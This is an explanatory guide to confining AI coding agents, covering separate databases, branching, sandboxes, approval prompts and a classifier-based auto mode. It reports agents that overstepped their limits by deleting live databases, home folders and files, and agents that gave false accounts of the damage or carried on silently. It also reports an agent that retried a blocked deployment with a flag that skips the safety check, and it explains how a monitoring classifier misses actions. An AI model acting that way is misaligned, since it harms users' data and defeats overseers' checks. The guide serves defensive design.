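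Temporary access tends to become permanent because nobody has a reason to complain about it. An engineer who gets write access to production for one repair in May may still have it in November. The company can find such cases by checking everyone who has write access against the list of open faults, and asking about anyone not named there. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to do these reviews. Credentials that expire automatically need less checking, as long as none were issued without an end date.

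Connectors need a separate check because a database connector usually has all the rights of the login used to set it up, which was probably whichever one the person had to hand. If that login can write to the database, so can the connector, even when a product manager only wants to know how many people booked last week. Salomon and colleagues list such over-broad connectors among six recurring patterns of excess access. A tool in the connector's list that can run any database command or delete records is a sign of this problem. Some connectors offer a read-only setting, but a setting in a file on the laptop is weaker than a read-only database role, because the agent may be able to edit the file but cannot change its role.

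### What the limits cost

Tighter permissions slow down repairs. An engineer who used to correct a wrong booking in a minute now has to describe the fault, find a colleague and wait for a credential, perhaps while customers cannot book. Product managers have to ask an engineer for every correction to live data. Agents may also finish less of their work. When Goel restricted an agent to a short list of tools, it stopped using more powerful tools than it needed, but it succeeded in six runs out of ten instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

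The more serious problem is that people feel pressure to share credentials. If the product manager needs a booking changed before a customer arrives and the engineer is about to board a plane, the quickest solution is for the engineer to send the password in a chat message. The product manager, and any agent on the product manager's laptop, can then use the database as the engineer. The log records their changes under the engineer's name, and the password stays in the chat.

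The remedy, as Reason said of the railway shunters, is to provide a quicker permitted way. The company can measure how long the emergency route takes from request to access. If it takes longer than getting a password from a colleague, people will ask the colleague. Requests that come up every week need a narrower tool. A button on the admin page that cancels one booking at a time would let the product manager do the job without an engineer, and nobody could use it to delete 40,000 bookings with one click.

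A founder who works alone has no colleague to give approval or share duties, but can still use separate logins. NIST recommends that people with privileged accounts use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The founder could use an everyday login that opens only the development and staging copies, apply the same limits to the agent, and keep the production login in a password manager that asks for a fingerprint. The fingerprint check adds a few seconds each time the founder needs production, but the agent cannot pass it.

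## Building a separate development environment that people will use

The booking company's rules allow the product manager and the agent to do almost anything to the development copy, so an engineer has to build one that is good enough to work in. Engineers put up with a copy that takes half a day to install, but a product manager who sees an error message on the first morning will probably ask for a login to the live site instead.

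### The parts of the environment

A **disposable application** is a fresh copy of the website and the services it depends on, created for one person or task and deleted afterwards. *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026) describes the version at Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software. Modal published the account and rents out the virtual machines Ramp uses. Every 30 minutes, a scheduled job downloads Ramp's latest code, installs whatever the code needs and saves a snapshot of the disk. When a product manager or designer sends a request to Ramp's agent, Inspect, a new machine starts from the latest snapshot within seconds, with a database and the other services already on it. Smaller companies need less setup. At the software company Ranger, anyone can use the office chat to ask an agent for a change, and Ranger's *Why You're Overthinking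 Background Agents* estimates that the connecting code takes about 500 lines if the product already starts on a laptop.

The copy has **its own database**, with a separate address and password in the settings file. If each person has their own database, the agent can no longer delete practice bookings that a colleague spent the morning preparing.

The copy of the booking website needs stand-ins for the outside services that charge cards and send confirmations. If it uses the real ones, a test of the cancellation page could refund a real customer, even if the copy has a separate database. Payment companies usually offer a test mode with its own keys and invented card numbers, in which no money moves. For email, a small program can accept every message and show it on a web page instead of delivering it, so the product manager can still check the wording. People most easily forget the services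 that run on a schedule, such as one that texts customers the night before they arrive.

A **preview address** is a link that opens the changed version in a colleague's browser, with nothing to install. Designers at Adobe publish prototypes to an internal hosting service with one click. Before that, prototypes stayed on one person's machine or were shared as screen recordings. The address should require a company login, and the page should be labelled as a preview so that nobody enters a real booking there and loses it at the next reset.

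**A reset** has to restore the data as well as the code. According to Replit, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint on its platform leaves the database as it is unless the user selects an extra option. A user whose agent has emptied a table could therefore roll back and recover the old code but not the data. One button that replaces the whole copy with a new one is easier to understand. The reset should take a few minutes at most, because people will keep working in a broken copy if setting up a new one takes an afternoon.

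### Which data to put in it

The development site needs data, because nobody can judge a change to a booking list with no bookings in it. The company can use invented records, a masked copy of the production data, or a branch of the production database.

Invented records generated by a script put no customer's privacy at risk, but they tend to be too tidy, with every guest having a short name and paying on time. Neon calls such scripts fragile and criticizes test data that looks nothing like production data. Neon has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells databases built for branching, but the scripts do break when someone changes the table layout.

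Salesforce's *From Prompt to Prod* recommends starting in a light sandbox, which has the system's structure but none of its records, and then testing in a full copy of production. The full copy contains customers' real details until someone masks it. In a masked copy, a program has replaced private values with realistic false ones, and Salesforce sells a tool that does this. Masking generally covers only the columns that someone has listed, so it can miss a phone number that a receptionist typed into the notes or a column that an engineer added last week.

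A branch starts with exactly what production contains and shares production's storage until one of them changes, a technique called copy-on-write.

| Data | Realism | Privacy | Cost | Damage it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records | Low, because the odd cases are missing | No customer details | Little storage, but somebody has to maintain the script | Faults that only real data would reveal reach customers |
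| Masked copy | High, except in the masked columns | Good, if the masking covers every private column | Full storage for each copy, plus the time to copy and mask | A leak of whatever the masking missed |
| Branch of production | Exact at the moment of branching | None: the agent can read real names and send them to the model | Small while the branch changes little | A leak of every customer's details, or test messages to real customers if the email stand-in fails |

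With any of these methods, `DELETE FROM bookings;` empties only the copy, so the choice depends on the other risks. An engineer can also combine methods by masking one copy overnight and then branching it for every session, which gives each person realistic data in seconds without real names. Invented records are enough for the booking company to begin with, because a product manager mostly changes pages and wording. The company should have a masked copy ready before anyone changes how the site calculates prices or cancels bookings.

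### Copy-on-write with 40,000 bookings

A database stores its rows in fixed-size blocks. If 80 bookings fit in a block, 40,000 bookings fill 500 blocks, not counting indexes and logs.

1. An engineer creates a branch. The storage system writes a new list that points to the same 500 blocks, and copies no bookings.
2. The product manager changes one booking in the branch. The system writes a changed copy of that block and points the branch's list to it. The branch now has one block of its own and shares 499 with production, whose list still points to the original.
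3. The agent runs `DELETE FROM bookings;` in the branch. PostgreSQL carries out a deletion by marking each row as deleted, which changes every block, so the branch now has 500 blocks of its own. Production still has all its bookings.
4. The product manager resets the branch. The system discards its list and its 500 blocks, and writes a new list.

The branch takes up the most space in step 3, when it appears to be empty. The space saved therefore depends on how much data people change. Fifty branches that each change ten blocks add 500 blocks to production's 500, whereas fifty full copies would add 25,000. Tsechoev (2025), in *DBLab 4.0*, advertises an open-source branching tool whose storage and computing costs do not grow with the number of copies. The storage claim is nearly true when people make small edits in their branches, but false when an agent rewrites every row.

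According to fn2, a cloned PostgreSQL database can be ready in 300 milliseconds if someone shut the original down cleanly before taking the snapshot, or in 30 seconds if it was still running. The delay comes from each clone having to replay a log of recent changes before it accepts connections. To avoid shutting down production, the engineer prepares a separate master copy, shuts that down and clones it.

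A branch can also start from an earlier point in time. Neon describes how Replit used this to let people preview an earlier version of their app with its data from that time, typically up to seven days back. But a branch that shares blocks with production is not a backup, because a failure of the shared storage destroys both.

### What Replit changed after July 2025

After the agent deleted its live records, SaaStr admitted that no one there had considered that the preview and the live app might share a database. Replit's chief executive announced separate databases within 72 hours, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported in July 2025 that the feature was in beta. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced a redesigned database pane that made the two databases easier to tell apart.

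Replit states in its current documentation that its agent cannot modify the production database. The agent changes the development database and reads production through a replica. `DATABASE_URL` has a different value in each environment. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes to table structure from development to production. It first flags those that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production for testing them, and waits for the user's approval. Users can still turn on editing and change production records by hand.

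SaaStr agreed that separating the development and production databases would have prevented the deletion, but objected that nobody could enforce a true code freeze on Replit. The lack of a freeze matters less once the databases are separate, because the agent's unwanted edits stay in development until somebody publishes them.

For some apps the separation took much longer than 72 hours. Users can copy, or "remix", a Replit app, and under the old system the remix could keep the original's database address. Both apps and their published versions then used the same data. Replit told owners to compare the addresses of the two apps and move to a separate production database. It shut the shared databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the SaaStr deletion.

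Users also had to learn what the separation meant. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a thread on Replit's forum, one member thought Replit had given non-technical people the tools without really explaining why or how to use them. In another thread, *Database Sync after deployment*, a user worried because records they thought they had put into the app were missing from production. Publishing copies the database's structure but not its records, so the separation was probably working as intended. A user who doesn't know this might try to fix the problem by copying the development data to production, which on Replit overwrites the data already there.

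### How companies give non-engineers a place to work

In *How My Coworker Who Didn't Know 'cd' Shipped to Production*, Stratton describes a design lead at the database company Tiger Data who asked which command would take her terminal to the right folder. She had been there for about two weeks and had already shipped a feature to one of the company's internal production apps. The feature was a searchable collection of logos, colours and typefaces, with an editor for making images.

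She works through a coding agent and types `/pr` when she has finished. This runs the automatic checks and tests, has a second agent review the code, and opens a draft pull request. A script on her laptop blocks changes from going straight to the main version of the code, and so does the server. Stratton wrote most of this in a week, usually after the agent had done something wrong. The two also share a screen every few days to work through problems, and Stratton doesn't plan to automate this. This is one enthusiastic account of an internal app, and it doesn't show how well the arrangement would work for an app that handles customers' payments.

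One of Tiger Data's checks, a script that runs before the agent does anything, helps prevent wrong-target actions by confirming that the agent is about to use the development database. If it is about to use the production database, the session opens with a warning that the agent is instructed to deal with first. This check is weaker than the block on the main version because it relies on the agent, which Stratton reports mostly follows written rules but sometimes ignores them. The script would be safer if it ended the session instead of only warning the agent.

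Adobe found that its designers preferred the coding tools its engineers use, but had trouble setting up GitHub, access keys and connectors. Those who succeeded then had to start from an empty project. Adobe built Protopack, a desktop application that prepares the environment, signs the designer in, connects internal services and offers templates that resemble real Adobe products. Designers use Protopack to make prototypes, and Adobe is still exploring how they might work safely in production code.

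Designers at Atlassian, which makes software for teams, work in production code. They download it, have an AI agent start the app on their own machine, and adjust details such as the glow around a cursor before sending a small pull request to the engineers. Atlassian advises them not to work this way on business logic, code whose performance is fragile, shared components, or anything involving security or compliance.

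Cloudflare's reference design is a vendor's plan for a whole company, not a report of experience. It has a development area where employees build and preview applications, a pipeline that checks them, and a production area where the finished applications run. Each application gets its own database and can access only the storage that someone has explicitly attached to it, so a mistake in a lunch-ordering app can't reach the data in a holiday-booking app. A register records each application's owner and data sources, which helps when the person who built it leaves.

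The consultancy InterWorks sorts applications into four tiers by who will use them:

- **Tier 1:** only the person who built it, on their own machine. These need almost no oversight.
- **Tier 2:** colleagues. Deployment is automatic, after an AI review that an independent developer oversees.
- **Tier 3:** clients. A person reviews the code, and each application has its own deployment process.
- **Tier 4:** the public, or several clients on one system. A person reviews the code, and has to make sure that no client can see another's data.

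InterWorks has seen non-developers get from an idea to a deployed app in less than a day, though it says these were basic apps. The scheme puts the most effort into apps that would affect the most people, but an app's audience is a poor guide to what it can destroy. Under the scheme, a script that one person runs on one laptop is in tier 1 even if it holds a production password. PocketOS's token came from a small job like this. A company that copies the scheme should also move an application up a tier if it can change live data.

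In Conffab's *Enabling Safe AI Experimentation for Non-Technical Founders*, a former head of engineering says the founders she worked with asked for new pages, buttons and videos, but never for database changes. She suggests that a sandbox for such people could therefore contain only the visible part of the site, and that they would talk to an engineer whenever they needed a new connection to the back end.

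### When the copy differs from production

Tests on the copy cannot catch a fault that depends on a difference between the copy and production. Replit's *Production Databases*, for example, warns that the company's development and production databases run on different infrastructure and differ in storage limits and in how programs connect. The development database does not use encrypted connections, while production expects them, so code written for one can fail on the other. Publishing also leaves out some parts of a database, such as triggers, which are actions the database performs automatically when a row changes. If the booking company's development copy used a trigger to free a room after each cancellation, the published site might accept cancellations but leave the rooms blocked, without any error message.

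The copy can also include too few applications. Stockman, in *How Engineers Can Enable Designers To Ship Production Code Safely*, describes a project at Relevance AI, where she is a designer with no engineering background. She had a week to build sign-up pages for people who came from a new billboard in San Francisco. Their web address carried a label that had to be kept through a login in one application and then used to fill in a message in a second. The label kept getting lost, which a copy of either application alone could not have shown. Stockman found the fault because she finished building in three days and had two left to test the whole sign-up process.

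Differences between the copy and the production system show up as faults that customers report soon after a release and that nobody can reproduce on the copy. The people who use the copy won't know what to look for, so if this happens repeatedly, the engineer should compare the two systems' settings, software versions and table structures, preferably with a script.

### When the copy is slow or awkward

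According to Workman, Ramp's team believed nobody would adopt an agent that was slower or less capable than one on their own laptop. Ramp did not require anyone to use Inspect, yet InfoQ (2026) reported in January that 30% of merged pull requests came from the agent. Workman put the share at about half in February, and Linear, another of Ramp's suppliers, now puts it at three quarters. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of the work came from non-engineers, but they suggest that people will choose a prepared environment if it is quick.

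Atlassian says getting a development environment to run is a critical difficulty for both designers and engineers. Engineers usually persist because it is their job. InterWorks expects that if staff find the approved route hard, they will put their apps wherever they like, without the security team knowing.

People can stop using the development environment without triggering an error. The signs are small manual edits in the production log during office hours, requests for a production login "just for today", and company apps on hosting accounts that nobody in IT recognises. The company can catch the problem earlier by timing how long a new colleague takes from opening the environment to seeing their first change on the screen.

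### When an address or key joins the two

A single production address in the copy's settings undoes the separation, as with the 87 tables that Madden discusses. Replit warns owners that it has detected an external database if their app still uses another app's database. Most home-made environments give no such warning, and everything appears to work normally.

The product manager can safely test whether the copy is separate from production by adding a booking under an absurd name in the copy and looking for it on the live site. If the booking appears there, the copy is using production's database. The test doesn't require an engineer, and the product manager should repeat it whenever somebody changes the settings. Labels are less reliable. On Replit, the workspace can display `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while connected to the development database, because that setting describes Replit's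 platform, not the user's app.

A production app can also be connected to staging by mistake. The speaker in the Conffab talk once released an app at eleven at night with the staging key for its analytics service still in it. For a week, data from real users went to staging, and the product team couldn't make sense of their numbers. A short script that compares the keys before each release would have prevented this, but the team had kept putting off writing one.

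The absurd booking reveals only a connection that the copy is using. It won't reveal a production password that sits unused in a file until an agent finds it. The engineer can prevent that password from working in the copy by blocking the copy's network access to production. Stripe's *Minions* describes how the payment company runs its coding agents on machines that start in ten seconds and have no access to production or the internet. Because the machines are isolated, Stripe lets the agents work without asking for permission. The developers in the case of the two dropped tables also let their agents work without permission prompts, but those agents could reach production. Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that were written entirely by agents and reviewed by people.

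### The harmful change that passes

Suppose the product manager asks the agent for a nightly job that clears out abandoned bookings by deleting any still unpaid after 30 days. The agent writes the job and tests it on invented records, in which everyone who plans to come pays by card within a week, so it deletes only the abandoned bookings. Colleagues open the preview address and like the shorter list, and the company releases the job. But the real customers include businesses that pay by invoice after 60 days, and on its first night in production the job deletes 3,000 of their bookings.

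The deployment pipeline sent the job to production like any other approved change. Nobody had chosen the wrong database or misplaced a password. The company would have had a better chance of catching the problem with a masked copy of its production data, which would have contained the unpaid invoices, but only if someone had checked which bookings disappeared. Replit's automatic scans would not have helped, because they check an app for unsafe dependencies and exposed secrets before it goes live, and this job contained neither.

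When a user publishes a Replit project after renaming a column from `phone` to `mobile`, Replit prompts them to confirm the rename. If they don't confirm it, Replit treats the old column as removed and deletes the phone numbers in it. A founder without engineering experience may not understand the question, and could lose the data even though the agent has worked safely in development all week. Publishing also covers the whole project, so a half-finished experiment can go live along with the small correction the founder meant to release.

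## Confining the agent on the machine where it runs

A separate development environment keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting the live bookings. But the agent may still run on the product manager's laptop, which holds years of documents, family photos and any password the engineer missed. A process sandbox limits what the agent's commands can do from that machine.

### What the limits cover

The operating system applies the limits to each command and to every program that the command starts. It checks which file or network address a program tries to use, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. Many agent programs also filter commands by their text, but an agent can accidentally get past such a filter. For example, a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual delete command, doesn't stop a Python script that deletes files with `os.remove`.

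Anthropic's October 2025 post *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read and change files in the folder where the agent is working, but cannot change files anywhere else. The agent may still be able to read a password in another folder unless someone adds a rule that hides it. Cursor users can list files that the agent should ignore. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains that Cursor's sandbox makes those files completely inaccessible on Linux.

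A few files inside the project need protection too. Git, the program that records a project's history, can run scripts called hooks whenever someone saves a version. If an agent changed a hook, the script would later run outside the sandbox. Cursor therefore blocks changes to hooks, and the code editor Zed stops agents from writing to `.git`, the folder that holds the hooks and the history.

Claude Code doesn't let a sandboxed command connect directly to the internet. The command can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and prompts the user to approve new ones. Zed is stricter by default and blocks all network requests until the user allows them.

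Both limits are needed. With only the file limit, the agent could take the production database's address and password from the project's own settings file and empty the database. With only the network limit, it could add a command to the start-up file that every new terminal window runs, and that command would later run with full network access.

### Restrictions, containers and virtual machines

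There are several ways to build these limits, and they differ in how much of the computer the agent shares with its user.

| Method | What it isolates | Time to start | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The agent's commands, which still run among the user's own files and programs | A few milliseconds | Works with the tools already on the laptop, but each operating system needs its own version |
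| Container | The agent's view of the files: it sees its own set, plus any folder that someone shares with it | Usually under a second | Somebody has to install the project's tools in it, and it normally runs only Linux programs, even on a Mac |
| Small virtual machine | Nearly everything, because it has its own disk and its own kernel (the core of the operating system) | From under a second to many seconds | Uses the most memory, and files have to move in and out |

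For Cursor on the Mac, Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines because they start slowly and take up memory, and containers because they would have limited users to Linux programs. They chose Seatbelt, a restriction system that has been part of macOS since 2007. Apple has discouraged its use since 2016, but Chrome still depends on it. On Linux, Cursor combines Landlock, which restricts files, with seccomp, which blocks dangerous requests to the kernel. Windows has no good equivalent for general programming tools, so Cursor runs its Linux sandbox there inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

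Those objections matter less on rented machines like Ramp's, which start from a prepared snapshot.

A virtual machine is the strongest of the three barriers, mainly because a fault in the laptop's own kernel is harder to exploit from inside it. This helps more against attacks than accidents. To prevent accidents, the company should first check which folders the agent can write to. If someone shares the whole home folder with a virtual machine, the agent inside can delete the photos in that folder as easily as it could without the virtual machine.

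### One delete command, inside and outside the folder

Docker, which sells container software, describes a developer who gave Claude some routine maintenance. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

It names three project folders and then `~/`, which stands for the user's home folder. The developer lost documents, family photos, years of project files and saved passwords.

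Suppose the same command runs on the product manager's Mac, in a sandbox that permits changes only in the project folder, `/Users/pm/booking-site`.

1. The agent program starts a shell inside the sandbox and passes it the command. The shell replaces `~/` with `/Users/pm/`.
2. `rm` asks the operating system to delete the first file in `tests/`. The system checks whether the user may delete it and whether it lies in the permitted folder. Both answers are yes, so the file goes, and so does everything else in the three folders.
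3. `rm` moves on to the home folder and reaches `/Users/pm/Documents/lease.pdf`. The user may delete this file, but it lies outside the permitted folder. The system refuses with `Operation not permitted`, and `rm` tries the next file.
4. `rm` eventually reaches `/Users/pm/booking-site`, because the project is itself inside the home folder. The sandbox permits changes there, so `rm` deletes the rest of the project.

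The product manager keeps the documents and photos but loses any project files that exist nowhere else. Zed's rules would also preserve the project's history, because the agent cannot write to `.git`.

When the sandbox blocks a command, as in step 3, some agent programs ask the user whether to run it again without the sandbox. If the product manager agrees, the command deletes the documents too.

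AI agents have repeatedly deleted users' home folders by accident. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access and switched off the sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the home folder's location, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar accident, in which the agent mistook the home folder for a temporary backup. A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder should prevent both accidents.

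### A link that leads out of the folder

A deletion that starts in one folder can destroy files in another. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses past stock-options data, and most of its tasks went well.

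Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what went wrong when the agent had to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk.

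Suppose `mirror\prices` was a junction to `project\prices`. The agent's script treated the junction as an ordinary folder and emptied it, which deleted the files in `project\prices`. A careful script would have removed only the junction and left those files intact. Every path in the script's list began with `mirror`, so a person reading the list would have seen nothing wrong.

The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post is gone.

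Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2. On a supported system, it would have helped only if the mirror had been the only permitted folder. Seatbelt and Landlock check a file's actual location, so they would then have blocked any deletion in the live project. But if the developer had started the agent in the live project, as people usually do, the sandbox would have allowed all of those deletions.

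### Damage inside the permitted folder

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages in his course documents, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's November 2026 report, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* adds that he returned from lunch to find a message admitting the mistake, and later recovered the files through Dropbox.

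Limiting the agent's file access would not have saved the documents, because the agent needed permission to change them in order to renumber the pages, and the same permission normally covers deleting them.

This is the more common situation, judging by the largest study of how agents damage files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, first posted in April 2026, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub. They sorted these into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. For the incidents and attacks, they then recorded what happened:

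| Question | Answer, as a share of the cases where it was known |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42%, inside it 58% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of work 29%, partly or not at all 40% |

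A sandbox around the project folder could have prevented much of the 42% but very little of the 58%. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the rest, and then checked the agent's labels. Like the other collections of public reports, theirs cannot show how often these incidents happen.

They also traced causes and often found more than one per report. The model contributed to 168 cases, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. The agent program around the model contributed to 218 cases. In 77 of those, the program had rules for its own file tools, but the agent did the same thing with a shell command the rules did not cover. How users reviewed or approved actions contributed to 105 cases.

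### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. Their prototype, YoloFS, puts every change the agent makes into a holding area. The agent can see and keep working with the changed files, but the real files stay as they were until the user reviews the changes and accepts them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

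After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Restoring a snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses any command that tries to open a file no rule covers and asks the user about that file. The user's answer can become a rule that applies to the file no matter which command tries to open it next.

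YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the changes as normal, even when a release script deleted the source code after copying it. The real files were still intact at that point, but a product manager reading the list of changes might have accepted them too.

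The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes odd changes easy to spot. The YoloFS tests used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the prototype runs only on Linux and covers only files. Still, it deals with damage inside the project, which an ordinary sandbox permits, and it would have given Baude a list of deletions to reject.

### What the makers say it saves

Companies promote sandboxes mainly as a way to reduce interruptions. If a command cannot leave the project folder or reach the internet, the agent can run it without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% among its own staff, but doesn't give the number of people or sessions. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but don't say whether the two groups were doing similar work.

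The two percentages are not a fair basis for ranking the products, because Claude Code asked for approval before most commands by default and so had more prompts to remove. Neither company reports whether sandboxed agents caused fewer accidents, which would be harder to measure but matters more here.

Zhong and colleagues independently counted how often several agents needed the user to step in during 112 simple file tasks. For tasks inside the project, Codex, which ran its commands in a sandbox by default, never needed the user, while Claude Code needed an answer about 0.8 times per task. For files elsewhere on the disk, the gap was smaller, with 0.8 for Codex and 1.1 for Claude Code. Codex also made 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code, because it often tried a command in the sandbox, failed, and ran it again outside.

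### Requests to remote services

A process sandbox protects the machine where the agent runs, so it does not stop a request to a remote service made with a valid credential. The volume that PocketOS lost, for example, was on Railway's servers.

Network rules narrow this gap by allowing requests only to addresses on a list. The booking company's list might include the service that stores its code, the site where programmers download ready-made components, and the staging database, but it omits production's address. If the agent finds the old settings file and tries to send `DELETE FROM bookings;` to production, the rules block the command before it leaves the laptop.

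The list of allowed addresses is less useful when safe and dangerous requests go to the same address. A hosting company usually receives all its customers' instructions at one address, from reading a staging log to deleting a production database. If the agent needs that address, the list has to let every kind of request through, and only the limits on the agent's credential restrict what it can do there.

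A proxy that checks the content of requests can be more selective. The web version of Claude Code runs the agent in the cloud and sends all its Git traffic through such a proxy. Like Cloudflare's, this proxy keeps the real credential from the agent. It also checks, for example, that the agent sends code only to the branch the user chose. But someone has to write these checks for each service, and few companies will do so for every service they use. Even Anthropic has had to revise its designs after failures along permitted network routes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

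Network rules should cover the whole container or virtual machine, because connectors may otherwise run outside them.

### Why people switch it off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do. For example, a program that tests a website may need to start a browser, write to a temporary folder and download a component, all of which a strict sandbox blocks.

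Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox either stopped tests and builds from running or permitted the change that did the damage. When an agent program repeatedly prompts users to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox, they tend to turn the sandbox off permanently. The prompts are also hard to judge. In the 11 projects with hidden damage, Codex's sandbox blocked the command each time, and Codex then prompted the user to approve running it outside. The prompt showed a harmless-looking command but not the files it would delete.

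Bugs add to the annoyance. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported a sandbox that would not start on a recent version of macOS, one that could not look up internet addresses, and a sandbox process that kept running after the program restarted. Betts and colleagues wrote that about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

Agents also handle the limits badly if nobody explains them. Cursor's agents kept rerunning the same blocked command. They recovered much better after Betts and colleagues changed the error message to name the limit responsible. Before the product manager starts using the sandbox, the booking company's engineer can avoid many of these problems by running the project's tests and build in it once and allowing access to the folders and addresses they need.

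A sandbox can also be off even though nobody chose to disable it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some sandboxes fail inside containers without warning, and that commands then run without limits. On Windows, Zed does not support sandboxing for shells outside WSL, so a product manager with an ordinary Windows laptop may have no protection.

The product manager can check this in a minute by asking the agent to create an empty file on the desktop and to open a website that is not on the list. Both attempts should fail, as long as the product manager refuses any offer to run the commands outside the sandbox. If the file appears on the desktop anyway, the file limit is not working.

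## Deciding who approves a change to production

Even a company that tightly limits its agents has to release some changes to customers. It can require approval before each action an agent takes, with a prompt that shows the command and waits for an answer. It can also require approval before a finished change is released, when a colleague or an automatic check reviews it as a whole.

A company usually needs both. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with agents, treats the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while working as separate things to check. The booking company's agent could write a correct cancellation page but delete a colleague's practice data while testing it. A reviewer who reads only the page's code would see no sign of the deletion.

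### Approving every action

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Someone who reads every command will still approve 99.5% of them if 199 of 200 are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people were paying attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

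The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone with a real database. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product. But even if people were three times as careful with their own systems, most dangerous commands would still get through.

Even a careful reader could not judge some approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, also gives the user the least information.

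Many people approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node script, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect only habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust in agents.

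### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. By 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes how it works:

1. The agent program lets some actions through without a check. These include reading and searching files, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse through the project's history.
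2. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons before it decides.
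4. A blocked agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic designed the classifier around overeager actions from its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. When a safety check stopped a deployment, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In other cases, an agent searched for different tokens after a login error, as the one at PocketOS did, or tried to change the layout of a production database.

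The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, "Clean up the PR" does not give an agent permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

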